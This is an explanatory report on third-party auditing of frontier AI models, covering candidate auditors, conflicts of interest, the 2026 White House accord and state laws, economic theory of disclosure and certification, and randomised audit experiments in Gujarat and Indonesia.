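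The argument for using accountants is that they have experience with evidence and professional rules. ACCA's *AI assessments* describes accountants as already equipped to evaluate systems and interpret data. ACCA is a professional body for accountants, and its members would sell these assessments. For the legal chatbot, an accountant would be well suited to trace five changes in state law through the company's records, but might not know how to get the chatbot to write malicious software.

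Desai similarly concedes that neither a technical nor an assurance background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Technical evaluators understand models and attacks, while assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, so a mixed team is the natural solution. Desai also describes a conflict of interest common to consulting and certification, in which a firm helps a developer design its safety controls and then audits its own work.

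Contractors that already serve companies and governments could also carry out audits. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients, according to Curi. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, criticised many existing evaluations for focusing on performance and omitting measures such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. This criticism also promotes Booz Allen's own evaluations, but the omission would matter to any auditor testing the chatbot's code.

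### Government institutes and the White House

Government testers don't depend on fees from developers, and they may have information that private auditors can't get. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence among the US government's advantages. An auditor judging whether a model gives useful help with a nerve agent needs to know which details are dangerous, and much of that knowledge is secret.

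The US government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. On 8 November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. An informal reporting line gives political staff a chance to hear about an awkward finding before the public does, and perhaps to discourage it, though it does not prove that anyone altered a test result. The White House also favours letting the industry police itself.

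A government institute may also do little for transparency. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for testing models before release. Developers would give the government access for up to thirty days. The government has kept the resulting voluntary framework private, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. The public learns very little from the news that a model passed if it doesn't know the criteria, although secrecy about the details of a nerve-agent test is easy to defend.

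### Academics, journalists and rivals

Academics can choose their own questions and usually publish the answers. Danaé Metaxa's group didn't need any company's permission to test chatbots on abortion law. But its method would not have revealed how a developer decides when to release a model. Some academics also have grants or consulting work from the companies they study. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum treats embedded evaluators as a complement to broader access for independent researchers. This seems sensible, because each group can find things that the other can't.

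Journalists occasionally get internal evidence that a developer would never hand over. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that The New York Times reported, from company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face hack. A contracted auditor who interviewed the same staff might have heard these concerns earlier, or might have been given a prepared statement. Journalism is a poor substitute for regular auditing because it depends on an insider being worried enough to leak.

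Elon Musk has proposed that developers in the US and China review each other's models. Rivals have the skill to do this and a commercial reason to look hard for faults, but they also have a reason to copy what they see. Companies that review each other could also tacitly agree to be lenient. Some of Curi's sources thought the idea was unlikely to happen because the companies compete so fiercely.

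### Insurers

An insurer that passes an unsafe system may have to pay for the damage, which gives it a reason to audit carefully that most other auditors lack. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is an early example of a body tied to insurance. Desai reports that it has teamed up with the AICPA, the US accountants' association, to offer SOC 2 examinations together with certification against AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for AI agents. A SOC 2 examination is a standard review of a company's controls over matters such as data security, while AIUC-1 certification includes technical tests repeated every quarter. AIUC and the AICPA's members both stand to gain from selling more of these services.

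The incentive works best for losses that are frequent, easy to trace and small enough to insure. If the legal chatbot gives a law firm bad advice, the firm can show what it lost, and the insurer will want to know the error rate in North Dakota before setting a price. But if the chatbot helps a stranger write malicious software, the victims may never discover where the software came from. An insurer would also owe no more than its policy limit after a catastrophe, so it has no financial reason to care about damage beyond that limit. And it can protect itself by excluding a risk from cover, which doesn't reduce the risk.

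### Too few qualified people

All these candidates would draw on a small pool of people. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* even claims that no public or private institution has evaluated frontier models at scale. It suggests combining the research institute RAND, which can handle classified work, with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. Together they would cover two kinds of expertise that one organisation rarely has, though neither is an established auditor of models.

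In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, employing an estimated 12,500 people, or about 24 each on average. Outside assessors make up a fairly small part of this market, and only some of them could test a frontier model. Assurance firms, especially smaller ones, reported trouble finding and keeping suitable staff. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that auditors need to understand risks, regulation and the sector in which a system operates, and to be able to judge the system's effects on society. Technical roles also require detailed knowledge of complex AI systems. Firms mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use, and there is no clear route into the work.

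Good auditors are scarce, but there are many auditors whose quality nobody has established. The department found existing certificates of competence hard to judge, and no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issued any of them. It also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

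Some of the scarcity comes from a lack of equipment and information, which more training courses would not fix. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that auditing requires data and computing power that private companies largely control, and warns that enforcement will be weak if the only capable experts work for those companies. Developers may also be reluctant to share what an auditor needs because of concerns about trade secrets or security. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves, which serve the same purpose as the sealed area in the Gemini trial.

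### Remedies and what they cost

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. An audit report could name who chose the auditor, who paid, what other business the two had, and which team members recently worked for the developer or have close relatives there. Staufer and colleagues gave outside evaluators' reports zeros on this point, so there is plenty of room for improvement. But disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it, and a reader who learns that an auditor's spouse sits on the developer's board can't tell how far to discount the findings. Personal disclosures also require auditors to give up some privacy, which might put off a few good ones.

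Cooling-off periods, which bar people from auditing a company for some time after they leave it, deal with personal ties more directly. In a small field, the scope of the ban matters a great deal. Suppose 200 people could lead a deep audit of a frontier model, and half of them left a developer in the past two years, 20 from each of five companies. Barring them from auditing any developer for two years would leave 100 people, while barring them only from auditing their former employer would leave 180 for each audit. The narrower rule looks clearly better as a starting point. A matching restriction on moving from auditor to developer would discourage auditors from writing lenient reports in the hope of being hired, but it would also make recruitment harder, because working as an auditor would limit people's careers.

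Accreditation can exclude incompetent auditors if the accreditor knows how to judge competence. The UK department decided in September 2025 that it was too early to accredit assurance firms widely, because their services vary so much and few suitable standards exist. It had similar doubts about certifying audit processes, since a certificate could suggest a consensus on methods that doesn't exist and could make the methods harder to update. Under one well-known cybersecurity scheme, many firms opted out of certification because of the cost. Certification took an average of six months to a year, and an AI developer might replace its model in that time. The department chose to start with individuals, through professional certification or registration, but warned that even an official professional body might be premature.

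The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, which helps explain the interest in making it a profession. A registry could at least let buyers identify auditors and take action against bad ones. It could also protect established firms from new competitors, and Desai warns that assurance must not become too expensive for smaller developers. A reasonable first step would be to register auditors under light requirements, then tighten the requirements as methods settle.

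A developer could still choose the most lenient accredited auditor. For that reason, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Developers would opt in and pay fees that finance the system, and the government would directly oversee the auditing firms. An auditor who wrote a harsh report on the legal chatbot would then no longer depend on its developer for the next job. In a field experiment in Gujarat, India, environmental auditors reported more truthfully under a similar set of reforms.

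Assigning auditors also has drawbacks. The clearinghouse might send a team with the wrong skills, and each new team would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning. It could reduce both problems by choosing at random among qualified teams and keeping each one for a few years. The political risk is harder to remove. The Federation wants private auditors to do the technical work partly because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have constrained the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But whoever controls the clearinghouse would still control who audits whom, and the reports about CAISSI suggest that this danger is real.

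Pooled funding can also work without a clearinghouse, if companies or governments pay into a common fund. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million or more, so auditing all six signatories once would cost at least $6 million. Large AI companies could easily afford that, so the main obstacle is probably the fund's design rather than money. If contributions are voluntary, a developer that expects a bad report can stay out or threaten to leave, and if a few large companies provide nearly all the money, they may influence the fund together. The fathomai newsletter, which promotes independent verification bodies, describes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* a policy framework that combines pooled funding with licensing and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. A compulsory levy would be more secure, but it would require a law.

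### What the rules currently require

The two-page accord has four layers of control, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for hacking, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

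"As intended" is a weak criterion, because the company decides what it intends. A developer that built a filter to catch only crude requests for malicious software could pass if the filter caught them reliably. The reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish them. Because the third layer allows either an "auditor" or an "evaluator", a company might also satisfy it with a set of tests instead of a fuller audit.

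Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, noted that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball found no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that he also suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over it and promised to name someone to oversee it. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time, but this looks unlikely at federal level for now. Duball described Congress as at an impasse at the end of September, with Trump still opposed to legislation.

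Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises three sets of measures that state legislatures enacted in 2026. The coalition is optimistic about them, as would be expected of an advocacy group that gave input on the Illinois bill and testified for the Californian ones.

- **Illinois** has made the audits that begin in January 2028 an annual duty, under SB 315. The law also sets rules on auditors' access, on keeping records and on publishing results. Developers must publish a safety framework and update it annually, which gives the auditor some written criteria to work from.
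- **California** has divided the task between two laws. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit.
- **Virginia** has so far only commissioned a study. HB 797 directs a state commission to recommend legislation for licensing auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

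Illinois therefore has the strongest audit requirement, while California has the strictest control over who may audit. If officials interpret "AI audit" broadly, California might require academics and journalists to join its registry before testing a chatbot without the company's consent, even though they are the auditors least dependent on developers.

According to Tech Policy Press, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI specifies when independent assessment is required. Developers can comply only if qualified assessors are available. The European think tank interface has urged the EU's AI Office and member states to build up a market of assessors through competitions and grants, and to consider expanding governments' own capacity to evaluate models.

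In the UK roadmap, the government of the time promised a consortium to develop the profession, a framework of the skills auditors need, work on what information they should be able to see, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. These plans could give Britain better auditors in a few years. But the roadmap does not require developers to commission an audit or publish one, so a developer with something to hide could still choose not to hire an auditor.

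*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), 2026) says that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. It also cautions that, under all of these schemes, it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. CDT cites New York City's law on audits of hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

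## What theory predicts about audits and disclosure

The White House accord lets developers choose their auditors and keep the reports private. This freedom would do little harm under the conditions assumed in a well-known economic argument, because developers with good results would publish them anyway and everyone would assume the worst about the rest. Those conditions mostly don't hold for AI, and later economic models of certifiers and rating agencies are less reassuring.

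### Why silence can be a bad sign

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100 and knows how many are in each box. The seller cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples later and hold the seller to any claim, but the seller may be vague or say nothing. If a label promises "at least six apples", the buyer can conclude that the box contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising at least seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer can conclude that a box without a label is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

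Economists call this process unravelling, and it is easier to follow with several sellers. Suppose five developers' legal chatbots answer 95, 90, 85, 80 and 75 per cent of questions correctly, and law firms pay according to the accuracy they expect. If nobody publishes a score, the firms expect the average, 85 per cent. The two best developers gain by publishing, which lowers the average among the rest to 80. Then the developer at 85 gains by publishing, and after that the one at 80. The worst developer has no reason to publish, but the firms can infer its score because it is the only one that hasn't.

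Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a more general version, in which a salesman holds many pieces of data and may conceal any of them. The salesman can always get an accurate estimate from the buyer by showing everything, and so never accepts a lower one. Because a rational buyer's estimates are right on average and never too low, they can't ever be too high. The salesman therefore gains nothing by concealing data.

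### Where the argument fails for AI

Unravelling requires at least five conditions:

1. Buyers can check the seller's claims at negligible cost.
2. The seller knows how good the product is.
3. Disclosure costs the seller nothing, apart from what buyers think of bad results.
4. Buyers can tell when the seller is withholding something.
5. Buyers draw the right conclusion and act on it.

Developers' claims are rarely easy to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world, which is too vague to verify. Most developers' claims seem closer to the doctor's, as Chaudhury's results suggest. Developers also control access to their models, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that researchers who probe the models risk losing that access or facing legal threats.

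Grossman describes a partial remedy for claims that are too costly to verify. A seller can offer a full warranty, and buyers will suspect any seller who offers less. For example, the chatbot's developer could promise to compensate law firms for every wrong answer. Like insurance, a warranty would work badly for malicious software and catastrophes.

Developers often don't know how good their models are, which lets those who know they have low scores hide them by staying silent. Suppose many developers are spread evenly over the same five scores, but half of them have never measured their chatbot's accuracy. Law firms can't tell these developers from those hiding a low score, so they expect accuracy of about 83 per cent from any silent developer. Developers who know that their score is 80 or 75 now gain by staying silent.

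Disclosure can also help a competitor. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory with verifiable evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability. If the laboratory issues a warning, others can defend themselves, for instance by patching software. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so a rival may infer from the warning that the laboratory is ahead and may speed up its own research. The laboratories with the most valuable leads lose most from this, so they withhold warnings more often. A developer that stays silent about a danger may therefore be a very capable one.

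In Ding's model, rewarding laboratories for warnings produces more warnings, but over a range of conditions it also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. Adding a confidential channel can reduce this reaction to public warnings. If a laboratory's only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt both laboratories, its voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk despite the race. Nobody has tested these predictions on real developers. Ding cites Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found serious software vulnerabilities, but says public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

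Milgrom's proof also assumes that the buyer can verify a claim such as "I have reported everything I know", but outsiders seldom know how many tests a developer ran. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. The salesman then presents the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. If a developer runs 200 tests and publishes the ten best results, a reader who makes that assumption still knows very little about the other 190.

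Well-informed buyers may not act on what they know. In an experiment reported in *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants could make a series of decisions themselves or delegate each one to an AI system chosen from a pool of ten, some of them poor. Showing each system's accuracy improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. But in a pool with many poor systems and full information about all of them, participants delegated only about 58 per cent of decisions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time. They did around 20 per cent worse than if they had delegated everything. The researchers decided what to disclose, so the experiment doesn't show how people interpret a seller's silence.

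### Why a certifier may reveal little

An auditor could check claims that buyers can't check themselves, but an auditor who sells certificates has its own interests. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best to reveal only whether quality is above some minimum standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

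*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) explains how this is possible with an extreme case in which the certificate contains no information. Suppose chatbots are worth anything from $0 to $100 to a buyer, and $50 on average, and developers cannot prove their own quality. A certifier sells a certificate to any developer who pays just under $50. If buyers assume that an uncertified chatbot is worthless, every developer except the very worst will pay, because otherwise it would have to sell for nothing. Buyers learn almost nothing, and the certifier keeps nearly all the money. Developers buy the certificate for the same reason that Grossman's seller discloses, which is that buyers are suspicious of silence.

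Celik and Strausz's main model fits AI more closely, because its sellers are unsure of their own product's quality. The certifier can reveal what sellers already believe, through the package each one chooses, and it can run tests that produce new information. A monopolist certifier fully reveals sellers' beliefs but runs less informative tests than would be best for society, and sometimes runs none. This is because good sellers value informative tests most. If the certifier offered such tests to weak sellers, good sellers would be tempted to take the same package, and the certifier would have to lower the price it charges good sellers to prevent this. This is discouraging for AI audits, whose main purpose is often to find defects that the developer doesn't know about.

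*Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2022) presents a model in which the certifier's most profitable scheme leaves some sellers uninformed and gives the market only partial disclosure.

Some existing labels fit this pattern. *Coarse Grades* notes that pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory typically keep exact test results confidential. In the US, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its actual energy use. A coarse label can also serve the public, because a developer whose chatbot scores 91 per cent might refuse a test that publishes the exact score but accept one that reports only "above 90".

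### Shopping for a favourable rating

Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) finds instead that, over a broad range of conditions, the market works less well with two credit rating agencies than with one. These agencies judge how likely an investment is to default. In the model, the company issuing the investment sees the rating first and pays the agency only if it wants the rating published. Some investors allow for these incentives, while others take ratings at face value. A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance of a good rating.

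Unlike rating agencies, Lizzeri's certifiers commit in advance to a rule about what they will reveal. Rating agencies avoid inflating ratings mainly because they fear losing their reputation. AI auditors currently look more like rating agencies, because developers can influence what the auditors publish. Bolton and colleagues also find that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings for important clients and during booms, when more investors are trusting. Both conditions seem likely in AI, where a few very large developers would supply much of an auditor's income.

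Shopping can mislead people even if every rater is honest. Bolton and colleagues describe a model by Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) in which agencies report truthfully, but noisier information gives issuers more opportunity to exploit naive investors. Suppose three honest auditors measure the legal chatbot's accuracy, each with a standard error of four percentage points, and the developer publishes the highest score. On average, that score will be more than three points too high. Rules that only keep out biased auditors would not solve this problem.

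Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay in advance, regardless of the rating. In their model, this removes the incentive to inflate ratings but doesn't stop issuers from shopping for a better one, so they also want agencies to disclose every rating an issuer requests. Paying in advance may weaken an agency's incentive to do careful work, so they suggest that someone oversee its methods. Even then, a developer could informally consult several auditors before hiring one. The field experiment in Gujarat suggests that payment and selection matter in practice.

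### Easier to check, but not better

These economic models mostly treat a product's quality as fixed, but Power (1999) argues in *The Audit Society* that audits change the organisations they examine, often for the worse. According to LSE, where Power is a professor, the research found that organisations were adopting quantitative performance measures to make themselves "auditable".

Suppose an auditor requires the legal chatbot's developer to show that a lawyer approved every update. If the lawyer signs forty files in an afternoon, the developer will meet the requirement without improving the chatbot's answers about North Dakota. The answers could get worse if the lawyer used to spend that time correcting them. Power also argued that auditors had moved towards checking an organisation's own monitoring system instead of its work. The accord's question of whether controls operate "as intended"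 encourages this kind of audit.

Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as audit society*, objects that Power never defines "audit" and so treats very different activities as one thing. Maltby also thinks Power ignores the people who would gain from audits that worked, such as employees and creditors who could have cut their losses if auditors had warned them of a company's collapse. The rules that auditors check can be useful in themselves, since product standards help keep dangerous electrical goods off the market. An audit can also embarrass the client who paid for it. Maltby's example is a 1997 Ernst & Young audit that revealed lethal dangers to Nike's workers in Vietnam.

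One case cannot show how often this happens, but it counts against the strongest version of Power's thesis, in which audits only provide comfort. Critics also asked why the effects of auditing persist. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) explains this with a theory of the audit trail, in which keeping records for auditors gradually shapes how staff approach their work.

Much of the disagreement depends on how closely what auditors check matches what people care about. An auditor can test a chatbot's answers directly, so a higher score usually means a better chatbot, unless the developer has trained it for the test. Safety culture has no comparable test, and Power's worry seems much stronger there. To find out who is right, researchers would need to measure outcomes that the auditors didn't check.

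### How much a pass should reassure

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 models have a serious defect, and auditors wrongly fail 5 per cent of sound models. Of the 800 sound models, 760 pass. The value of a pass then depends on how many of the 200 defective models also pass.

| Share of defective models the auditor catches | Defective models that pass | All models that pass | Chance of a defect after a pass | Chance of a defect after a fail |
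|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 800 | 5% | 80% |
| 30% | 140 | 900 | 16% | 60% |
| 10% | 180 | 940 | 19% | 33% |
| 5% | 190 | 950 | 20% | 20% |

Before the audit, the chance of a defect was 20 per cent. A pass from the best of these auditors reduces it to 5 per cent, while a pass from one that catches 10 per cent of defects barely changes it. An auditor that catches only 5 per cent of defects passes defective and sound models equally often, so its pass gives nobody a reason to change their estimate. Milgrom calls such a result neutral news.

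The certificate would look the same in all four cases. The auditor's past record wouldn't help much to tell them apart, since between 80 and 95 per cent of models pass in every case and nobody knows the true number of defects. Researchers can measure the catch rate directly by giving the auditor models with known defects and counting how many it finds.

A reader also needs to know how many auditors the developer tried. Suppose a developer can go to two auditors, each of which catches 80 per cent of defective models, and publish a single pass. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, a defective model has a 36 per cent chance of at least one pass, and the chance that a model with a published pass is defective rises from 5 to about 8 per cent. With ten auditors, that chance would be about 18 per cent. For this reason, Staufer and colleagues want audit reports to cover possible "opinion shopping"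 and any non-disclosure agreements.

How an auditor treats missing evidence can matter just as much. Suppose half the developers with defective models withhold the records that would reveal the defect, and the auditor passes any model it can't fully examine. The share of defective models the audit catches then falls from 80 per cent to 40, and a model that passes still has a 14 per cent chance of being defective. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends letting auditors report insufficient evidence as a valid finding, so that a developer can't secure a pass by withholding information.

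The result also depends on which developers seek an audit. If only careful developers volunteer and 2 per cent of their models are defective, a model that passes has less than a 2 per cent chance of a defect, even if the auditor catches only one defect in ten. Readers might credit the audit for this low risk, although the audit barely reduced it.

A catch rate measured in a trial may not hold when the auditor's own money or future access is at stake. Such an auditor is most likely to give the developer the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often will be with a frontier model. To limit these conflicts, Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit and that everyone else involved disclose any they hold.

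## Randomised experiments with auditors and public audits

Theory predicts that auditors overlook more when the audited company chooses and pays them, but not how much more. The best measurements come from outside AI, in studies of factories in India, village roads in Indonesia and local governments in Brazil. In each case, the kinds of audit were assigned at random, so a later difference between the groups is probably an effect of the audits and not just of which organisations volunteer for them.

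### Factories in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and reports to the state regulator. On paper, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report.

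Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these safeguards did little. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At such low prices, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

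The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, picked at random, in 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result.
2. **Central payment.** A common fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
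3. **Backchecks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, unannounced and at the same spot in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The remaining plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took unannounced readings at a sample of these plants, which showed how honest ordinary audits were.

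For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent of readings above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures lay between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' figures. The auditors seem to have invented numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

Across all pollutants, the engineers found about 56 per cent of readings within the limits, while auditors reported about 85 per cent. The gap of 29 percentage points is the rate of false passes, or the share of readings that auditors reported as compliant when the plant was over the limit. The rate is based on readings rather than plants because one plant could pass honestly on one pollutant and falsely on another. Under the new system, the false-pass rate was about 5 per cent.

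If all the errors favoured the plants, these figures imply that auditors under the old system caught about 35 per cent of violations, and that about a third of the readings they passed were really over the limit. Under the new system, they caught about 86 per cent, and roughly 8 per cent of passed readings were over. The true rates will differ somewhat, because pollution can change in the days between two measurements.

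Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system. Stricter tests of auditors' competence would probably not have fixed the inaccurate reporting, because the same firms could report accurately when the incentives were right.

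About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) For one common measure of organic waste in water, that difference would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30.

This result is less certain than the one about honesty. Almost all of the fall was in water pollution, and the estimated effect on air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system also raised the estimate. It shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

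The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three points, which could be due to chance. The plants that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest ones, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. It ordered or threatened a shutdown in over 70 per cent of cases where it found a plant at more than ten times the limit. It did so in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where the plant was less than 50 per cent over, so plants slightly over the limit had little reason to fear an honest audit.

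### Which part of the package worked?

Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment cannot show whether assignment, payment, backchecks or bonuses made the auditors more honest. Testing every combination of the four would take 16 groups of about 30 plants each, and Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small even to test each change separately. Some combinations would also be impossible, because bonuses for accuracy require backchecks to measure it.

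The researchers argue that higher pay, backchecks and random assignment depend on each other. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money and write the same report. If there are backchecks but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps auditors win work. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking the measurements.

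The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. Bonuses for accuracy began at the start of the second year, and the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system jumped at the same time, by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This timing is consistent with an effect of the bonuses, although something else might also have changed then. When engineers unexpectedly rechecked a plant under the old system, its audit firm tended to report more accurately afterwards.

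Lawmakers adopting one of the payment models proposed for AI auditors could easily copy only the cheapest part of the Gujarat experiment. A clearinghouse that assigned auditors to developers but never rechecked their work might help, but the experiment would not be evidence for it, because it tested assignment and rechecking together.

### Twice as many inspections

The same team ran an overlapping experiment in Gujarat on inspections by the regulator's own staff (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

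The researchers' explanation is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, half get less than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be the dirtiest may get ten. In Duflo and colleagues' simulations based on the experiment, inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Extra random visits would often go to plants that were too clean to be worth punishing or that the regulator was already watching closely.

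The audit experiment changed whether the regulator could believe auditors' reports, including those about the worst polluters. It didn't depend on extra visits, since auditors were supposed to come three times a year under both systems. The 2018 study supports this reading because it found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

Proposals for AI audits differ over whether they should be yearly, quarterly or continuous. The Gujarat results suggest that frequency may matter less than accuracy and targeting. If auditors suspect that a developer's new coding agent is dangerous, they should be able to spend most of their time on it. A schedule that gave every product equal attention would resemble the random inspections. But an auditor with this much discretion could also choose to ignore problems, so someone would have to check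 how the auditor used it.

### What India did next

The regulator in Gujarat adopted much of the package. According to 3ie (2019), which funds impact evaluations and supported this one, the regulator's leadership approved random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, a press release from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, also describes random assignment and double-checking. Neither source mentions paying auditors for accuracy. It is unclear whether the improvement lasted. The experiment covered only two years, and the researchers warned that the engineers doing the backchecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

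India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules on environmental audits that require auditors to be randomly assigned to projects. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, so a company might still pay its auditor directly. One clause also lists audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company behind the project) among an auditor's tasks. This is hard to reconcile with random assignment and could let companies still choose their auditors in some cases.

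The rules do little for public transparency. Auditors must keep all information about a project confidential, and unauthorised disclosure counts as misconduct. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an analysis on the Indian legal blog Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could undermine public participation and auditors' credibility.

### Village roads in Indonesia

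*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) varied the chance of being audited, whereas the Gujarat experiment varied the quality of audits that were already compulsory. The experiment covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme, typically around $8,800 per village. Government auditors normally visited about 4 per cent of such projects. Olken picked some villages at random and told them before construction began that they would certainly be audited and that the auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

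Olken measured how much money went missing without relying on the auditors. After the roads were finished, a separate team of engineers dug ten holes in each one to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Since some material is always lost during construction, the team also built four short test roads with known quantities of material and measured how much of it the engineers could later account for.

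About 28 per cent of reported road spending was missing in villages with the usual small chance of an audit, compared with 19 per cent in villages certain to be audited. Olken puts the effect at about eight percentage points, or roughly $700 on a typical project. Estimates vary with the method. One, for the road alone, is below five points and could be due to chance, while those that include culverts and retaining walls are consistently around nine.

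Most of the effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit. Olken found no significant difference between villages that auditors had already visited during construction and villages they visited only after the engineers had taken their measurements. This fits Brundage and colleagues' suggestion that expecting an audit may make an AI developer more careful. The Indonesian villagers, though, knew that the audit was certain and that their neighbours would hear the results.

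Even so, almost a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that were certain to be audited. Auditors reported at least one problem in 90 per cent of the villages they visited, but most were breaches of procedure, such as incomplete receipts or a badly run tender. These may look suspicious but rarely prove theft. Punishment seems to have mattered too. Where the village head faced an election within two years, missing spending in audited villages fell to about 6 per cent.

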